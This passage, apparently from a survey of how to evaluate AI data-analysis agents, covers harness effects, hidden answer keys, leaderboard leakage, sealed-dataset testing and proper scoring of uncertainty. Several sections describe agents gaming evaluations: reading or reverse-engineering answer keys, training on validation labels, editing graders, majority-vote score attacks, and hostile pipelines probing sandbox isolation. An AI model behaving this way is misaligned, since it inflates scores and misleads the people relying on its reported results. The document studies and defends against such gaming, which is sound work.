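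Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences in pass rates, of 0 to 8 percentage points, when they ran the same models on the same tasks with different harnesses. Only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed far more, by a factor of up to 40. The choice of harness can therefore have little effect on accuracy when tokens are plentiful but still determine which agent finishes under a tight limit.

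Even modest differences can change which model comes out on top. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks and asked how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their estimates ran from 0.151 to 0.852. In slightly simplified notation, they define the reliability of a model ranking as

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MH}^2/n_H + \sigma_e^2/(n_T n_H)}$$

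Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. The variation from some models suiting particular tasks better than others do is $\sigma_{MT}^2$, the equivalent for harnesses is $\sigma_{MH}^2$, and the remaining variation is $\sigma_e^2$. There are $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses.

Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by $n_T$ but does not change $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H$. If $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is half as large as $\sigma_M^2$, reliability with a single harness cannot exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With three harnesses, the limit is about 0.86. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 for the benchmarks they studied. Many of those benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates of the harness effect are uncertain.

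This limit applies to claims about models. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of fixed model-harness pairs were very reliable, at 0.935 or higher, so a company that plans to use a particular agent can learn a lot from testing that agent alone.

There is less evidence from data analysis, but Zhang and Li ran Claude Sonnet 5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and Biomni, and it answered all 18 single-cell questions correctly in both. When they reversed the evidence in the data, the agent changed its answer to match in 52% of runs with Claude Code and 67% with Biomni. Biomni had only one run per question, so chance could easily account for that difference. Still, equal accuracy under two harnesses does not mean the agents used the data in the same way.

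## Hidden answers and grading outside the sandbox

Equal tools and time limits make a comparison fairer, but a score means little if the agent can find out what the grader expects. The evaluator therefore has to hide the grading material from the agent. Depending on the test, this material may be a single answer, the labels of many records, the grading program, or the process that generated the data.

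### What an evaluator may need to hide

In Yang's health-records task, the answer key is "yes" with an odds ratio of about 1.85. An agent that found this number could copy it, or it could fit models until one returned 1.85 and submit that model with working code. The second approach would be harder to detect, because the transcript would show a real regression behind the submitted number.

In a prediction task, the agent gets labelled training records and has to predict the labels of thousands of test records. If it found those labels, it could submit them directly, or it could add the test records to its training data and produce a model that looks ordinary but has an inflated score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, provoked this behaviour in agents that develop machine-learning models. They gave the agents direct access to the validation examples,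 which normally serve only to compare models, and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. For several tasks, the team had also shrunk the validation set or added wrong labels, which made memorising more rewarding. The count therefore shows that agents can exploit visible labels, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

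If an agent can edit the grading code, it can give itself full marks. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) improve training code over many scored trials, and an external evaluator measures every score outside the code they can edit. An agent therefore gains nothing by printing a better score or a false running time. An agent that can only read the grading code can sometimes still exploit it. If the grader skipped missing predictions, for example, the agent could answer only the easy rows. In StemBench, Avanesyan and colleagues give agents the scoring rule but not the program that applies it.

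The process that generated the data is harder to classify. Yang's simulation program contains the true effect, so an agent that found the program could read off the answer. But a description of the process can also be a legitimate part of the question. StemBench has three tasks on simulated brain activity that reveal different amounts:

- For parameter recovery, the agent gets a full description of the simulation and must work back from a noisy signal to the settings that produced it.
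- For family identification, the agent must name the type of equations behind each of 45 recordings, so the equations stay hidden.
- For the "digital twin" task, the agent predicts how a simulated brain responds to an intervention. It gets most of the model but not the settings that determine how the brain is operating.

### How StemBench grades a submission

StemBench's host-side grader takes the same two inputs in every task, the folder that the agent submitted and the location of the hidden answers.

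In the simulated version of the solar problem, the agent receives 100,000 spectra of polarised light, each with the 11 physical parameters that produced it, and 10,000 test spectra without parameters. For each test spectrum, it submits a low, a middle and a high estimate of every parameter to the grader. It also submits its own code for calculating a spectrum from the parameters.

The grader compares the estimates with the hidden parameters, which gives a recovery score $R$. It then runs the agent's code on the middle estimates and compares the resulting spectra with the observed ones, which gives a consistency score $F$. The combined score is $\sqrt{R \cdot F}$. Quite different parameters can produce very similar spectra, so an agent could match the observed spectra well with the wrong magnetic field. If $R$ is zero, the combined score is zero no matter how well the spectra match.

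Code that an agent submits could read the hidden answers when it runs during grading, because the answers are then on the same machine. StemBench therefore runs that code in a separate container with no network and no access to the answers. Any benchmark that accepts programs as submissions needs a similar precaution.

### Scores between a baseline and an expert reference

A raw score of 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing what an easy or a good solution would score. Avanesyan and colleagues therefore gave each StemBench task two reference scores, which they obtained by running real submissions through the grader. The baseline score $b$ comes from a submission made without domain knowledge, such as one that predicts the same value for every case. The expert reference score $e$ comes from a reproduction of a published method. The writers of the expert solutions did not consult the grading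 code, so they could not tune their solutions to it.

For an agent's score $s$, the share of the distance it has covered is

$$\frac{s-b}{e-b}$$

The best average on the Higgs boson task is 0.48, which is about 28% of the way from the baseline score to the expert score. The best average on recovering neural activity from a brain-scan signal is lower, at 0.19, but is about 52% of the way. Avanesyan and colleagues report raw scores beside the baseline and expert scores instead of these percentages, because the percentages lose information when the baseline and expert scores are close together.

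They tested eight models with three runs each per task. The table gives the highest of the eight averages.

| Task | Baseline | Expert reference | Best model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for new particles | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Identifying top-quark sprays | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Detecting unusual collider events | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Solar properties, simulated data | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
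| Solar properties, real data | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Supernova classification | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Family of brain-model equations | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Higgs signal with uncertainty | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Autism classification from brain scans | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Simulated brain's response to an intervention | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Settings of a simulated brain | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
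| Neural activity behind a brain-scan signal | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

At least one model beat the expert reference on each of the first seven tasks. On four of them (the particle search, both solar tasks and the brain-model equations), only Gemini 3.1 Pro did so. The expert reference is a single published method, so an agent that beats it may still do worse than the best an expert could do.

The remaining five tasks require agents to give well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, identify hidden causes, estimate the effect of an intervention, or make a diagnosis that carries over to hospitals outside the training data. The gap between the best average and the reference varies a lot by task. On autism classification, the best average was just below the reference, and one run slightly exceeded it, but on the intervention task the best average was closer to the baseline than to the reference.

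An average score also combines how well an agent can do with how reliably it does so. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.53 on the particle search, but its best run scored 0.93, above the expert reference.

Of the 288 runs, 88 scored exactly zero. Of these, 15 had valid submissions, 17 had invalid ones, and the other 56 have no recorded validity result, so they could be either. A valid submission can score zero because several metrics give no points to a prediction that is no better than a trivial one.

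Conversely, 47 runs with invalid submissions scored above zero. A valid StemBench submission must include the files someone would need to reproduce the work, including a README with a working command, but the grader can often score the predictions without them. Faroughy and colleagues define validity more narrowly in Collider-Bench, as a complete, well-formed set of non-negative numbers, and give no credit without it.

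### How scores leak the answers

StemBench reports format errors to agents during a run but never shows them a score. This avoids a leak found in prediction contests, where repeated scoring can reveal a lot about the hidden answers even when nobody can access the answer key.

Suppose that 100 people guess at random on 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. Each expects to get 50% right, with a standard deviation of

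$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of 100 such guessers will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 54%. On new labels, the same guesser would fall back to 50%. An agent that submits 100 random guesses and reports the best one gets the same false improvement.

An agent can score higher by combining random guesses, a method Blum and Hardt describe in *The Ladder*. It submits the guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every label. The guesses it keeps match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 labels, 100 guesses give a final score of about 57%, and 1,000 guesses give about 71%. The agent never looks at the data, so it would still score 50% on new labels.

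### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it clearly beats the submitter's previous best. Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the error rate of submission $t$ on the hidden labels, and $\eta$ a margin chosen in advance. The leaderboard then shows

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. The first submission always gets a score because there is nothing to beat. With a margin of 3 percentage points, an agent that submitted the 100 random guesses would usually see only one or two different scores. It could no longer tell which of the other guesses were slightly better than chance, so the majority vote would have little to work with.

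The possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, $k$. With the Ladder, the limit on the error grows only with $(\log k)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the square root by 10, but $(\log k)^{1/3}$ by only about 1.26. The drawback is that submitters don't learn how well an unsuccessful attempt did.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, using a version of the rule that sets its own margin, and the rankings barely changed. The competition had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the rule doesn't harm honest competitors. The evidence that it helps comes from their simulated attacks.

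### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for checking many findings against the same hidden data, or holdout set. The analyst has full access to a training set but can only ask questions about the holdout set, such as how often a certain model predicts correctly on it.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the finding held up. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that an analyst can't locate the holdout answer by watching exactly when the response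 changes.

The method can therefore answer a huge number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. However, the mathematical guarantee requires a lot of data. If an evaluator sets the budget at one and wants 100 answers, all accurate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem imply a need for about 5.5 million hidden records. The guarantee covers the worst case, and smaller sets may work well in practice, but an evaluator with a few thousand records can't rely on it.

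Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument for keeping feedback short. An agent that receives $k$ yes-or-no replies can see at most $2^k$ different sequences of replies. If any analysis fixed in advance has a probability of at most $\beta$ of giving a misleading result on the hidden data, an analysis chosen after the replies has a probability of at most $2^k\beta$. Ten replies raise this limit about a thousandfold, which is harmless if $\beta$ is one in a billion. A detailed score can carry many bits at once, so it raises the limit faster. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) likewise limits replies to yes or no.

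### Agents that submit many times

Bertran and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on AI agents running Claude Opus, which developed models for eight datasets ranging from census tables to images and text. Some agents saw the full validation score after each attempt, while others learned only whether the attempt had beaten the best so far. On data that neither group had seen, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight datasets.

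The formal limit is also more practical here than for Thresholdout. With 5,000 hidden examples, up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, we can be 95% confident that the measured accuracy of every best-so-far model is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

The agents that saw full scores didn't noticeably overfit either. This fits earlier evidence from people, which Bertran and colleagues summarise. Roelofs and colleagues, for example, compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that competitors and agents mostly choose among standard methods rather than using the scores to work out individual labels. An agent under strong pressure to raise its score might behave differently.

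To detect false improvements, Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise an agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens, then gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent should reproduce the improvement only if it came from a good general strategy rather than memorised validation examples. In the experiment where agents could read those examples, the check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

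The Ladder is harder to apply when copies of an agent run in parallel. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that the amount of hidden data must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. A copy with its own Ladder is like a separate account. Each copy's first submission gets a score, so 100 copies would receive at least 100 scores, and anyone who pooled them could use the majority-vote trick again. Using a single Ladder for all the copies avoids this.

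If developers try 50 versions of their harness on the same hidden labels and publish the best result, the score is partly due to luck, even if each agent submitted only once and saw no feedback. A final run on labels that nobody used to choose a version would remove this advantage.

### Errors in the answer key

A hidden answer key can still contain mistakes, and they may be harder to find because fewer people can check it. Nie and colleagues reviewed every question by hand when they brought existing data-analysis benchmarks into DSGym. They removed questions that were ambiguous, impossible to score or inconsistent with their keys, and corrected formatting problems such as conflicting rounding rules.

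One question in the QRData benchmark asked which of two causal relationships was more likely, but both were "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". The third option was that no causal relationship existed. A question in DAEval asked whether vaccination totals differed significantly between countries that used different vaccines. It required a yes or no and a p-value, but the answer key contained only "no", so the p-value could not be checked against it.

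Keys can also conflict with the data themselves, as Zhang and Li found for four benchmark questions.

Even a few errors in the answer key can matter when agents are good. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, an agent that answers every question correctly scores 95%. To score 100%, an agent would have to give the wrong answers too, which would suggest that it had seen the key or made the same mistakes as whoever wrote it. Comparing two agents' scores in the mid-nineties would then be a poor way to tell which one analyses data better.

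For their new biology questions, Nie and colleagues had one expert write and solve each question, and a second expert solve it from only the prompt and the data. They kept a question only if the two answers matched. This should catch most mistakes, but two experts with the same habits can agree on an answer that the question doesn't fully determine. One of the published examples asks for the number of genes in the largest group found by hierarchical clustering, and the expected answer is 19. The question specifies the correlation measure and where to cut the tree, but not the linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. The standard clustering function in Python's SciPy library uses single linkage by default, while the one in R uses complete linkage, and the two can produce groups of very different sizes. A careful agent could therefore get a different number and be marked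 wrong.

The simulated solar task has an exact answer key, and its grader leaves out parameters that the light cannot reveal, such as the direction of a magnetic field whose strength is zero. Nobody knows the true answers for the real solar images, so their key comes from an earlier program's estimates, which Avanesyan and colleagues describe as noisy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 0.82 on the real images therefore partly measures how closely it agrees with that program, and an agent that estimated the Sun's magnetic field more accurately could lose marks.

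## Freezing the analysis and rerunning it on new hidden truths

Matching an answer key that holds only one number is weak evidence that an agent did the analysis, even if the key is correct. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to measure the mass of the Higgs boson using real data from CMS, one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. CMS has already published a value of 125.04 GeV (the unit particle physicists use for mass), with an uncertainty of 0.12 GeV. The agent could submit that figure from memory.

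Synthetic data with a secret answer prevent this kind of recall, but a guess can still be close to the truth. Even when a sound analysis has the correct uncertainty, its estimate will miss the truth by more than that uncertainty on about a third of datasets. So on a single dataset, a poor analysis may well come closer to the truth than a good one.

An evaluator can ask the agent for a procedure instead of a number, then run the procedure on many datasets with different answers. Physicists have used the two main parts of this method, blind analysis and injected signals, for decades.

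### Blind analysis and injected signals

In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. To calculate the result, he needed the exact angle between his electron source and his detector. According to Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, he asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Dunnington measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis, so he couldn't steer his corrections towards a value he expected.

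Klein and Roodman give the speed of light as a classic suspected case of such bias. Four measurements from the 1930s differed by about 17 kilometres per second from the later, much more precise value. Klein and Roodman do not call this proof, because experiments that cluster around an older value may share a technique with an unnoticed flaw.

Modern experiments often hide the result in software. The KTeV experiment, which measured a small difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons, programmed its fit to return

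$$\text{displayed value} = \pm\,\text{measured value} + C$$

where the computer chose both the sign and the constant $C$ at random and kept them secret. Roodman explains that the random sign stopped the physicists from seeing which way a correction had moved the result. They removed the disguise only a week before announcing the value.

This works for people who agree to look only at the displayed value. It would be hard to impose on an agent that has the raw data and writes its own code, because the agent could compute the undisguised result in a few lines. Roodman also describes a method that suits agents better, in which the analyst settles the analysis on part of the data and then applies it unchanged to the whole.

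An injection test checks whether an analysis can find a planted signal. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to their detectors' data. According to LIGO, their colleagues knew that such a test was possible but treated the signal as real. They estimated that noise would produce a signal like it only once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

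The analysts found the signal but placed it in the wrong part of the sky and thought it looked like two black holes instead of a black hole and a neutron star. These errors came from the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. After the teams accounted for these bugs, the same analysis recovered the right values. In a benchmark built on injected signals, a correct analysis will likewise lose marks if the injected signal doesn't match the answer key.

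Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, distinguish two ways of injecting a signal. A hardware injection moves a mirror in the detector, so it tests the whole chain from instrument to result. A software injection adds the signal to the recorded data, which is easy to repeat many times. Physicists use hardware injections to check that software injections are realistic.

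### One pipeline and many hidden truths

Novák, Zhao and colleagues combined these practices into a test of AI agents in *HEP-Ex-Bench*. The agent receives a task, a list of required outputs, one public dataset and a standard simulation of the detector. The public dataset is also simulated, but has the same format as real CMS data. The agent can search the web for published methods and has up to seven and a half hours to write a pipeline, a program that takes such a dataset and returns estimates with uncertainties.

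The evaluator then freezes the pipeline and runs it offline on a set of sealed datasets, which the paper calls "sealed worlds". The agent never sees them and can't revise its code. There are four tasks:

| Task | What the pipeline estimates | Sealed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass | The boson's mass, and its production rate relative to theory | 40 |
| Higgs width | A quantity tied to the boson's lifetime, and its production rate | 30 |
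| Lepton calibration | Corrections to the detector's measurements of electrons and muons | 10 |
| Jet calibration | Corrections to its measurements of particle sprays | 10 or 32 |

The paper gives both numbers for jet calibration, ten in the main text and 32 in the appendices.

In the Higgs mass task, the mass differs from one sealed dataset to the next, and some datasets contain no Higgs bosons, so a pipeline that always returns 125 GeV is wrong on most of them. Each dataset also has one of 13 simulated detector profiles, which may shift or blur the measured momentum of particles, or make the detector miss more of them. A pipeline that only subtracts the error it found in the public dataset will be wrong on others. It has to estimate the detector's behaviour from each new dataset, for example by using Z bosons, whose mass physicists know very precisely.

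Novák and colleagues also varied the number of background events at random by more than the whole signal, so the file size gives almost no information about it. If they had added Higgs events to a fixed number of background events, a pipeline could have estimated the signal from the size of the file.

### Scoring an estimate together with its uncertainty

A physicist who reports a mass of 125.3 GeV must also report its uncertainty, because 125.3 ± 0.1 and 125.3 ± 2 support very different conclusions. Most of the tests covered so far score only the estimate. HEP-Ex-Bench scores the estimate and its uncertainty together, and compares them with an expert reference analysis that follows a published CMS method.

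For sealed dataset $i$, the penalty is

$$\Delta_i = \ln\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref},i}} + \frac{z_i^2 - 1}{2}, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - t_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the pipeline's estimate, $t_i$ is the hidden truth, $\sigma_i$ is the pipeline's stated uncertainty and $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref},i}$ is the expert reference's uncertainty. The quantity $z_i$, which physicists call the pull, is the error in units of the stated uncertainty.

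The logarithm rewards precision because it is negative when the pipeline's stated uncertainty is smaller than the expert's. The other part penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. This penalty grows with the square of the pull, which is the error divided by the stated uncertainty, so understating the uncertainty lowers the logarithm but increases the penalty.

A penalty $\Delta$ becomes a score through $e^{-2\Delta}$. Suppose a pipeline's estimate is off by exactly one reference uncertainty. Using one dataset and only the formula above, its score depends on the uncertainty it states:

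| Stated uncertainty, relative to the reference | Pull | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3 | 2.90 | 0.3% |
| Half | 2 | 0.81 | 20% |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Double | 0.5 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Triple | 0.33 | 0.65 | 27% |

The estimate has the same error in every row. The penalty for halving the stated uncertainty is far larger than the penalty for doubling it, which seems reasonable for science, where a false claim of precision can mislead others for years.

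The rule also rewards honesty on average. If a pipeline's errors typically have size $s$, its expected penalty is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma = s$, so a pipeline scores best when it reports its true typical error. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Because of the factor of 2 in the exponent, a pipeline whose stated uncertainties are accurate scores about $(\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}/\sigma)^2$. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a score of 50% means the analysis is as precise as the expert's would be with half the data.

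### A bias shared by every dataset

Suppose every estimate is too high by half its stated uncertainty. On one dataset, this looks like ordinary bad luck. Across 40 datasets, an average error of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Novák and colleagues therefore average the penalties over the $N$ sealed datasets and add a term for errors that point the same way:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i + \frac{z_\star^2 - 1}{2N}$$

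$z_\star$ is the average error over all the datasets, with more weight given to the more precise estimates, divided by the uncertainty of that average. Random errors mostly cancel, so $z_\star^2$ is about 1 and the extra term is close to zero. If the errors are in the same direction, $z_\star$ grows with the square root of $N$.

In this example, if the pipeline's uncertainties otherwise matched the expert's, it would score about 78% with the average penalty alone. The extra term lowers the score to about 61% because it roughly doubles the penalty for the shared bias.

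If the pipeline crashes on a dataset, the evaluator scores it as though it had returned the middle of the allowed range with a very wide uncertainty. In the Higgs mass task, each crash adds about 4.5 penalty points, so one crash in 40 datasets would lower an otherwise perfect mass score to about 80%.

The final score also includes checks of the method, such as whether the submitted statistical model fits the data, whether the report agrees with that model, and whether the model covers the standard sources of uncertainty. Each check adds a penalty with a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, while the measurement has a weight of 1. Novák and colleagues then report the result as a percentage of the expert reference's score.

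### An earlier competition with redrawn truths

*Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest forerunner, a competition for people. Participants had to write programs that estimate the strength of a Higgs signal with a 68% confidence interval. In the final phase, the organisers ran each program on 1,000 sets of 100 simulated experiments and drew a new signal strength for each set. They also changed the simulated detector without giving the program the details of the change.

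*Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (2025), which describes one of the two joint winners, gives the scoring formula:

$$\text{score} = -\ln\left[(w + 0.01)\,f(c)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the average width of the intervals and $c$ is the share that contain the truth. The function $f$ equals 1 when $c$ is close to 68% and rises when $c$ is much higher or lower. Narrow intervals therefore score well only if about 68% of them contain the truth.

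This formula counts only hits and misses, so an interval that barely misses is penalized as much as one that misses by a lot. A program could in principle exploit this by accepting misses on the hardest datasets, where it would return very narrow intervals, and slightly widening the others. HEP-Ex-Bench makes that a bad strategy because it deducts 4 points for a pull of 3 but only 1.5 for a pull of 2. The competition also supplied a table of ready-made variables, so participants didn't have to select the collisions or calibrate the detector, whereas agents in HEP-Ex-Bench have to do both.

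### How many datasets it takes to catch a bad analysis

Novák and colleagues tested their score on simple imitations of bad analyses. One, the "Memorizer", always reports 125 GeV with the expert's uncertainty. If the hidden mass is 125 GeV, its pull is zero and the single-dataset formula gives it 272%, far above the expert's score. If the hidden mass is 115 GeV and the expert's uncertainty is, say, 0.2 GeV, its pull is 50 and its score is effectively zero.

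Other imitations were harder to catch, such as an analysis that reports a third of the correct uncertainty or one whose results are always off in the same direction. On a single dataset, at least one of the bad analyses beat the expert reference in up to 35% of trials. That rate fell to about 3% or less with ten datasets and to less than 0.5% with twenty. The lepton calibration task uses ten datasets, which should therefore be enough to expose gross faults, though two competent analyses of similar quality would be harder to rank.

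The team also damaged the real expert analysis on purpose and scored the results on the Higgs mass task:

| Flaw | Share of the reference score |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties three times too large | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| Uncertainties too small | 34% |
| No calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half of the datasets | 1% |
| Reports a memorised value | Below 1% |

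The 88% looks surprisingly high beside the 27% that the formula gives for tripled uncertainties, probably because the evaluator recalculates the estimate and its uncertainty from the submitted statistical model instead of taking them from the report. An uncertainty overstated only in the report doesn't change the measurement score, and the check on the report penalises uncertainties that are too small but not ones that are too large. The 76% is more worrying, because an analysis that ignores some of its data can still score fairly well.

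The team tested the isolation with ten hostile pipelines that tried, for instance, to read the hidden truths, open a network connection or escape through links to other folders. Such tests are stronger evidence of isolation than a list of sandbox settings, but they cover only the attacks the team thought of.

### What the agents scored

Novák and colleagues gave each of eleven models nine sessions per task, three with each of three prompts that offered different amounts of guidance. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert reference score, give or take 8 points. GPT 6 Astra reached 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31%. No model with downloadable weights got above 10%.

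These averages combine tasks with very different results. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best single session on the Higgs mass, while GPT 6.1 Sol had the best on the Higgs width. No session matched the expert on the Higgs mass, the Higgs width or lepton calibration. Six sessions beat the expert on jet calibration, all of them by Gemini 4 Argon.

In the jet calibration task, the energy scale corrections from those six sessions were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. The expert's uncertainties were wide mainly because they allowed for the possibility that the simulation models the underlying physics wrongly. The sealed datasets don't vary that physics, so this allowance only lowered the expert's score. The wider uncertainties might have been right for real collisions.

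Results also varied a lot between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89% in its best session but averaged 49%. It can evidently produce a nearly expert analysis, but not reliably in a single session.

The most consistent weakness was overconfidence. Among the stronger sessions, errors were far more often too large for the stated uncertainties than too small. The agents often claimed about the same precision as the expert, but their estimates were less often close enough to the truth to justify it. This doesn't show that the agents calculated their uncertainties carelessly, because a biased estimate can also make the error too large. Some may have calculated their uncertainties properly for an analysis that had missed a detector effect.

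Language models are also overconfident when they have no data to analyse. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for rough numerical estimates with 99% confidence intervals. On average, the intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the stated uncertainties would be a little over a third of the right size. Those models are now old, and estimating from memory differs from fitting a statistical model, but in both tasks the stated uncertainties are too small. Epstein and colleagues corrected the coverage to 99% by adjusting the intervals afterwards. An agent could attempt something similar by simulating its own data and testing its pipeline on them before submitting it.

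### Limits of the simulated datasets

All the sealed datasets come from the simulation of one experiment. Novák and colleagues injected the signals in software, so their test cannot show whether the simulation resembles the real detector. LIGO's hardware injections help to check this. Novák and colleagues suggest adding datasets from other simulation programs, which would test whether a pipeline still works when the underlying physics differs from what it was designed for. The 40 Higgs mass datasets also share 13 detector profiles, so they cover fewer than 40 independent conditions.

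The percentages depend on choices that other physicists might make differently. For example, the check that compares the report with the statistical model has a weight of 0.5, so an agent that reports a third of the uncertainty its own model implies would have its score cut to a third. With a weight of 0.25, the score would fall only to 58% of its value. If the exponent were $-\Delta$ instead of $-2\Delta$, a session at 31% of the reference would rise to 56% with the same analysis. As the jet results show, a cautious expert reference can also make a high percentage easier to reach.

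Rerunning a frozen pipeline also tests a narrower skill than an analyst needs. A person who sees something odd in a new dataset can stop and investigate, but the pipeline can only do what the agent planned for. The test therefore suits experiments that process many similar datasets better than one-off studies, where the analyst's judgement about the particular dataset matters most.

Reusing the sealed datasets could gradually weaken the test. Novák and colleagues offer to score outside pipelines on the same datasets. A group that submitted many versions could therefore learn from its scores, as competitors do on a public leaderboard. Novák's team can prevent this by generating new datasets, which is much easier than finding new real ones.

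The simulator is the hardest part to copy in other fields. Particle physicists have spent decades building detailed models of their detectors, but Klein and Roodman warn that simulated events are often not realistic enough to pass for real ones. Other recent benchmarks use simpler artificial systems. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) generates hidden systems such as an electrical circuit with a fault or a network of causes with a confounder (a hidden common cause that can make two things look related). *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) generates scientific datasets together with questions, some of which are unanswerable from the data. Both can produce as many new truths as an evaluator wants, but good results on them are weaker evidence of how an agent would handle real measurements.

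*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents notice when their own tools are wrong by giving them simulators that may be flawed. Earlier benchmarks treat the simulator as the truth and don't test this. *SciResearch-Eval* also scores the uncertainty that agents report.

Yang's health records could support a simple version of the frozen test. The program that generates them could draw a different odds ratio for each new table, and the evaluator could run the agent's script on all of them. If the script adjusted for follow-up visits, its estimates would err in a consistent direction, and the error would show up in the shared-bias term. But the generator contains only the complications Yang built into it. Real medical records have others, such as a test result missing because the doctor thought the patient looked well, and a script could do well on every generated table without having to handle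 any of these.

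## Questions that can be answered without the data

An agent can't have memorized numbers from newly generated data, but most data-analysis benchmarks reuse published datasets. The model may remember those datasets, or what other people concluded from them, even if the sandbox is completely sealed.

### How agents answer without the files

A model may have seen the dataset itself, or a paper or textbook that reports its results. Nie and colleagues gave an agent a question from QRData, a benchmark of statistical and causal questions, without the data file. The agent had to say which group in a trial of acupuncture for migraine had a higher percentage of patients become pain free after 24 hours. It searched the folders, found no data and recognised the trial as a textbook example. It then typed the counts from memory, 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group,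 calculated both percentages and answered correctly. Someone who read only these last steps could mistake them for an analysis of the data file.

Agents can answer some questions from general knowledge. Another QRData question asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical. An agent without the file answered "categorical", because datasets usually record smoking status as a category.

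A question's wording can also reveal the answer. A question about why a treatment effect disappears after adjusting for age reveals that the effect disappears. Answer options can do the same if only one is plausible.

It is often hard to tell which of these an agent relied on. A model that had never read about the acupuncture trial might still choose the treatment group, since people expect treatments to work. In this case the recalled counts show that the model remembered the trial, but there is no such evidence when an agent only picks an option. In a blog post, Nie and colleagues attribute correct answers without data to memorisation, while their paper also mentions general knowledge and pattern matching, and withholding the files cannot distinguish between these explanations.

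### The no-data run

In a no-data run, the evaluator gives the agent the same question without the data files and marks its answer against the same key. This measures how often the agent can answer correctly without the data, for whatever reason. The prompt should ask for a best guess, because an agent that declines to answer gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly.

The evaluator then has to compare the score with chance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, so that guessing gets about 25 right. An agent without the data gets 55 right. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

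$$0.55 = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = 0.40$$

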